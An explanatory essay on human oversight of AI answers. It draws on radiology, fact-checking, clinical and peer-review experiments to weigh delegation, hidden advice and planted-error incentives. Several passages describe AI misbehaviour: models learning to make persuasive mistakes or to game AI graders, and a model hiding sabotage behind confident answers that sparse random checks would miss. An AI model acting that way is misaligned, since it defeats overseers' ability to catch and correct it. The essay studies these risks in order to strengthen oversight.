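Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. An adviser approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it approves 820 answers, of which about 1.2% are wrong. Now suppose that half the wrong answers come from a blind spot that the adviser shares, so it approves all of those. It then approves 865 answers, of which about 6.4% are wrong. An overseer who expected independent errors would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five. The overseer would be counting the model's evidence twice,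 much as the radiologists counted their own evidence twice, and may have no way to notice.

Xu and colleagues list shared blind spots as a known weakness of AI overseers, but none of these experiments measured how common they are. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 usually gave poor advice on how to check its own wrong answers, but each list of advice contained at least one useful lead, so it wasn't completely blind to those mistakes. Using a different company's model may not solve the problem, because forecasting errors correlated strongly across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

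Checking AI answers also differs from reading scans because an AI system trained on people's ratings could learn to make mistakes that people find convincing, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance in response to a radiologist's judgements. An adviser trained in this way, such as CriticGPT, could too.

Some evidence suggests that AI help could harm oversight. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and colleagues in which a model had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate. But those models had been told which answer to argue for. Neither of Recchia and colleagues' own experiments used a model trained specifically to convince the judge, which they agree would be a harder test.

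Such a model might not need any intention to deceive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression of one model, but one would expect this behaviour if training rewarded high ratings.

Training a model on an overseer's verdicts could also change which errors remain. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the overseer catches 90% of the errors in one half and 20% in the other, or 55 in total. If training leaves only 10 errors of the first kind but all 50 of the second, the overseer catches 19 of the remaining 60. The catch rate falls from 55% to 32% even though the overseer is as skilled as before. Nobody has measured this effect in the experiments above, where the models didn't learn from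 the participants' decisions.

The danger should be smaller where the measure of success doesn't depend on human judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used public benchmarks to measure ten problems in AI models, such as deception and flattery. AI agents found better ways to reduce these problems than 28 experienced researchers did with up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks could measure partly for safety, because without an objective test, flawed human judgment could let an AI researcher's errors go unnoticed.

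## Choosing whom to assist, and on which cases

An organisation whose AI assistant helps some overseers and harms others could give it only to the people who gain. It could also use the assistant on only some cases, hide the doubtful advice, or change how overseers work together. Each option requires predicting where the assistant will help, and doing so for individual people takes a surprising amount of work.

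### Testing one overseer

Suppose an overseer is right on about 85% of cases and judges 100 cases with the AI and another 100 without it. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.05

With a standard error of 5 percentage points, the overseer will appear to gain or lose more than 5 points about a third of the time even if the AI has no effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer would have to judge about 800 cases with AI and 800 without, all with known correct answers. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 2.8 minutes per patient without AI. At that speed, 1,600 cases would take 75 hours. They would take more than 500 hours at the 20 minutes that Recchia and colleagues' participants spent checking each AI answer.

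The comparison needs fewer cases if the overseer judges each one twice, once with assistance and once without. If the overseer is right one time and wrong the other on 10% of cases, about 300 cases would be enough, provided that the overseer has forgotten the first answer by the second reading.

Large measured effects also tend to overstate the true ones. Suppose true effects vary between overseers with a standard deviation of 3 points around zero, and one overseer gains 8 points in the 100-case test. The shrinkage formula from the radiologists' data gives this result a weight of 3² / (3² + 5²), or 0.26, so the best estimate of the true gain is about 2 points. The chance that the AI makes this person worse is still roughly one in five.

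A noisy test is more useful for a whole department. Under the same assumptions, giving the AI only to people who did better with it in the 100-case test would raise the department's average accuracy by about 0.6 points. Choosing people by the AI's true effect on each of them would raise it by 1.2 points, so the short test would capture half of a small possible gain.

Neither experience nor unaided skill reliably predicted which radiologists gained from AI assistance, so choosing by seniority would be much easier but unreliable. The balance between mistakes corrected and mistakes introduced also shifts with the AI's error rate, so a rule based on seniority could work for one version of a tool and fail for the next.

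### Sending each X-ray to the radiologist or the AI

Delegation means sending each case to the AI alone, the human alone or the human with AI help. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best rule for delegating their chest X-rays, using only the AI's prediction to sort the cases. The rule minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and radiologists' time, with time priced at $10 per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding. They didn't know what a missed finding costs in dollars, so they tried a wide range of values.

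For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed finding cost less than $100. At very high costs, radiologists would read 51% of cases, most of them without the AI.

Radiologists with AI assistance seldom get a case under this rule because the AI alone or an unaided radiologist usually does better. The AI alone was more accurate than assisted radiologists on cases where its prediction helped them, and unaided radiologists did better than the AI on cases where its prediction harmed them. Assistance also didn't save the radiologists time.

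A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction would get AI help on many more cases once a missed finding cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would have agreed with it anyway. So the argument for separating the radiologist from the AI rests largely on mistakes that training might correct.

The rule also handles one finding at a time, so it could send the same patient to the AI for one finding and to a radiologist for another. Radiologists who knew they were getting only cases that were hard for the AI might judge them differently. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the gains from answers they had already collected, and didn't try the rule on new radiologists.

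An organisation could also use a different AI. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers on the X-ray experiment, suggests that a slightly weaker AI could help a reviewer more if it used information the reviewer doesn't have. The reviewer and the AI would then share less evidence, so the reviewer would have less to count twice.

### Five ways to share the work of fact-checking

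In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) designed delegation rules and tested them on new participants. They recruited people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it gave a 70% chance of being true were true.

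There are too many possible policies to test, so the researchers looked for one measurement that would predict the results of any policy. This "sufficient statistic" is a curve showing how often people are right when they see each AI probability. To estimate it, they had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that each was true. When that probability was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. When it was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, but could have reached 81% by always answering "true".

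The curve shows that people did worse than the AI whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the best policy lets the AI decide those statements and leaves the rest to people. To predict the accuracy of any other policy, the researchers read the curve at each probability people would see and weighted the results by how often they would see it.

This works only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and not, for example, on how the AI reached it. That assumption can fail when people and the AI rely on the same evidence, as the radiologists and their AI did. In the fact-checking task, people's judgments and the AI's were only weakly correlated after controlling for whether the statement was true.

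In the second stage, 2,000 new people judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the share of these statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
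| People | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements, so people added some accuracy. But nearly all of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they kept added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The AI was unsure about those statements, so its probability gave people little information.

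When people had to make every decision, AI help raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, but they were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

Choosing cases also seems to matter more here than choosing people. Scores on comprehension questions, effort and accuracy on the first few statements helped predict how well someone would do with the AI. But tailoring the policy to different kinds of people would barely have improved predicted accuracy, because the policy designed for the average participant was already close to the best one for most participants.

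Unlike the radiologists, the participants gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight, but they were far too sure of their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Both experiments support dividing up the cases, though for different reasons, which is somewhat reassuring.

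In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers used the same curve to predict results with a newer AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would send only 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would beat Sol alone by about 0.4 percentage points. If people had to decide every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

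### Hiding doubtful advice

A hospital that wants a person to make every decision could still hide the AI's output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. Simulations of it usually assume that people who get no advice will decide as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three. Everyone handled the first three patients without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see an AI score for every condition or to see some scores replaced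 by a message that the model "defers to you".

The table covers only the conditions that the researchers had marked for withholding. The AI was wrong on about 89% of these.

| What the clinician saw | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

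The rate of unneeded treatments is a percentage of the conditions that patients didn't have, and the rate of missed treatments is a percentage of those they did have. Hiding the scores recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap of 7 points was not statistically significant. But clinicians still missed 11 more treatments per 100 than without AI. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

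Clinicians may have taken a missing AI score as a sign that the condition was absent, just as a missing prompt seems to have reassured some breast-screening readers. They may have done this even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the conditions with scores may have come to mind more easily.

The fact-checkers did about as well when the AI's opinion was hidden, perhaps because the AI withheld its opinion on the whole statement and they knew that 57% of the statements they received were true. A clinician who sees "defers to you" beside one condition and scores beside the other two has to guess what the message means. A hospital could add how often patients have the condition when the AI defers, although neither experiment compared messages with and without that figure.

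The harm also seemed to vary between clinicians. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 among physicians, who train for longer. Hiding the scores restored 13 points of accuracy in the first group but only 2 among physicians. In both groups, the rate of missed treatments was about 10 points higher than without AI. It rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used similar tools at work, compared with 13 among the others. The study was too small to test these differences, and the clinicians who had used similar tools were also older and more often physicians.

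A real system would probably do worse than this one, because it would have to predict which of its scores were wrong. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to hide every wrong AI score.

### Giving the AI's report to one of two reviewers

When two people check the same case, an organisation can give AI assistance to only one of them. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) analyses this choice for scientific journals, where an editor usually relies on several expert reviews of a manuscript. If all the reviewers see the same AI report, they may investigate the same issues and miss the same flaws. Gans shows that giving the report to only one of two reviewers can work better than giving it to both or neither, as long as it improves that reviewer's own investigation.

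A made-up example shows how this could happen. Each manuscript has one serious flaw, and an unaided reviewer finds it half the time. The AI's report identifies the flaw in 40% of manuscripts. A reviewer with the report always confirms a flaw that it identifies, but finds only 30% of the others, because the report narrows the search. That reviewer's overall success rate is 58%, so the report helps each reviewer who gets it. If the reviewers are otherwise independent, the results for the pair are:

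| Who gets the report | At least one reviewer finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| Neither | 75% |
| One | 79% |
| Both | 71% |

Two assisted reviewers together do worse than two unaided ones, even though each does better individually. This is entirely because assisted reviewers search more narrowly. If they still found half of the flaws that the report missed, the pair would find the same 85% of flaws whether one or both of them had the report.

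An editor who could check the AI's claims directly would also reach 85% by giving the report to neither reviewer. Giving it to one reviewer therefore makes most sense when an expert has to investigate the claims.

Bhargava, Loupos and colleagues argue in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that journals can't keep AI out of peer review. If both reviewers secretly use similar tools, their reviews are already not independent. Gans finds that sharing an official report can then help, if reviewers rely on it instead of on private tools that make similar errors.

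Gans's results come from a theoretical model, but he proposes a practical test. A journal could randomly vary who gets the report and compare how much the reviewers disagree, without knowing how good each manuscript is. An organisation with two overseers per case could run the same test. Disagreement alone wouldn't show who was right, so the organisation would still need some cases with known answers to measure accuracy.

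### The cost of careful checking

A reviewer also has to make the effort to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating this effort becomes more expensive as AI improves, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Careful checking improves the result only when the AI has made a mistake, so if mistakes are rare, a reviewer paid for good results can approve everything and earn almost as much.

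Suppose careful checking takes effort worth $1 per answer and catches 80% of mistakes, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct final answer. If the AI is wrong on 10% of answers, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to be worth the effort. At a 1% error rate it must be at least $125. At 0.1% it must be at least $1,250, and the employer would have to pay it on nearly every answer because nearly all of them would be correct.

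Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the necessary pay grows without limit under any scheme based only on accuracy. For simple bonuses, the minimum grows in proportion to one divided by the error rate, as in the example. For more complicated schemes, they prove only a much slower rate of growth, so a well-designed contract might avoid the faster growth. They assume that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that employers can't fine them.

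Some evidence suggests that people check less when the AI seems reliable. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, and their accuracy fell only slightly. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a summary of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that found a larger effect. Among 181 professional recruiters, those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a weaker AI or none.

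Giving the AI more authority may weaken motivation further. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an analysis by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which a manager loses motivation when an AI can overrule them.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong AI answers among the real ones and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, regardless of the AI's accuracy. In the example above, an employer who planted errors in 5% of answers would need to pay $25 for each one corrected. The expected cost would be $1 per answer, even if the AI's own error rate fell to 0.1%.

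The evidence for this scheme is theoretical. In simulations, a version that also chose which cases to check cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 70% to 80%. But the simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so the results don't show how real reviewers would behave.

Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that have already been corrected, which would be harder to distinguish from new ones. But nobody can plant an unknown kind of error. A bonus for catching familiar errors might draw attention away from unfamiliar ones, including any that result from blind spots the overseer's assistant shares.

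Planted errors could also supply known answers for testing each overseer with and without the assistant, like the hidden bugs suggested for code reviewers.

### Judging first and practising without AI

Overseers could record a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. They would then have to examine the case themselves, and they might find it harder to abandon their answer, whether it was right or wrong. If committing first lowers both a and h, it should help strong experts, who have more right answers to protect, but cause weaker ones to miss some useful corrections.

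The experiments described so far don't isolate how judging a case before seeing the AI's advice affects accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' participants judged first and still ended up no more accurate than GPT-4. The 35 radiologists who always read the X-rays before seeing the AI's predictions had no comparison group that read the same cases in the opposite order. For cases where someone later learned the answer, this rule would at least provide a record of how often each overseer switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong. But people might put less thought into their first judgment if they knew advice was coming, which would make the assistant seem more helpful than it is.

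The fact-checking results suggest that combining human and AI judgments by computer afterwards may be little better than dividing the cases between them. The best statistical combination of participants' answers and the AI's probabilities was right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 74.9% for dividing the statements between participants and the AI.

Another proposal is to take the AI away occasionally so that people keep their skills. Prasanna Tambe, who hosted the Wharton discussion, suggested this but offered no evidence that it works. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy doctors all kept doing some examinations without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland, so occasional practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. An organisation still needs unaided sessions to find out whether its overseers are losing their skills.

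### Does delegation give up the independent check?

In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide some statements alone. The AI was wrong on roughly 15% of them, but the policy still did better than the alternatives because people would have made even more mistakes. Even so, letting an AI decide cases alone seems to defeat the purpose of oversight, which is to have someone else check the AI.

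That comparison counts every error equally, but an overseer may care much more about one hidden act of sabotage than about a hundred factual errors. A model that concealed sabotage behind a confident answer would pass without human review. The method also requires knowing how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky could calculate this because they had the correct answers, which overseers often lack. On Xu and colleagues' deception tests, the AI's confidence identified its errors no better than chance.

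The objection is weaker for the cases left to people. Hiding the AI's opinion on those cases barely reduced the fact-checkers' accuracy, so an organisation might get independent human judgments on doubtful cases with little loss.

It could also send unaided people a random sample of the cases the AI decides. Suppose the AI decides 10,000 cases a month and people check 500 of them. If 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong and the checkers catch half of the errors they see, they will find about five a month. They would probably notice if the error rate tripled. But if the 10,000 cases included one act of sabotage, they would have only a 2.5% chance of catching it.

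Random checks can therefore show whether routine delegation is still working, but they give little protection against a rare disaster. The potential for serious or irreversible harm is a better reason to require a human check than the AI's stated confidence. Similarly, the radiology rule sends more cases to people as the harm from a missed finding increases. It still leaves about half of the cases to the AI however great that harm is, because the expert panel's diagnoses had shown where the AI was more accurate. An overseer without such a panel has much less reason to leave those cases unchecked.
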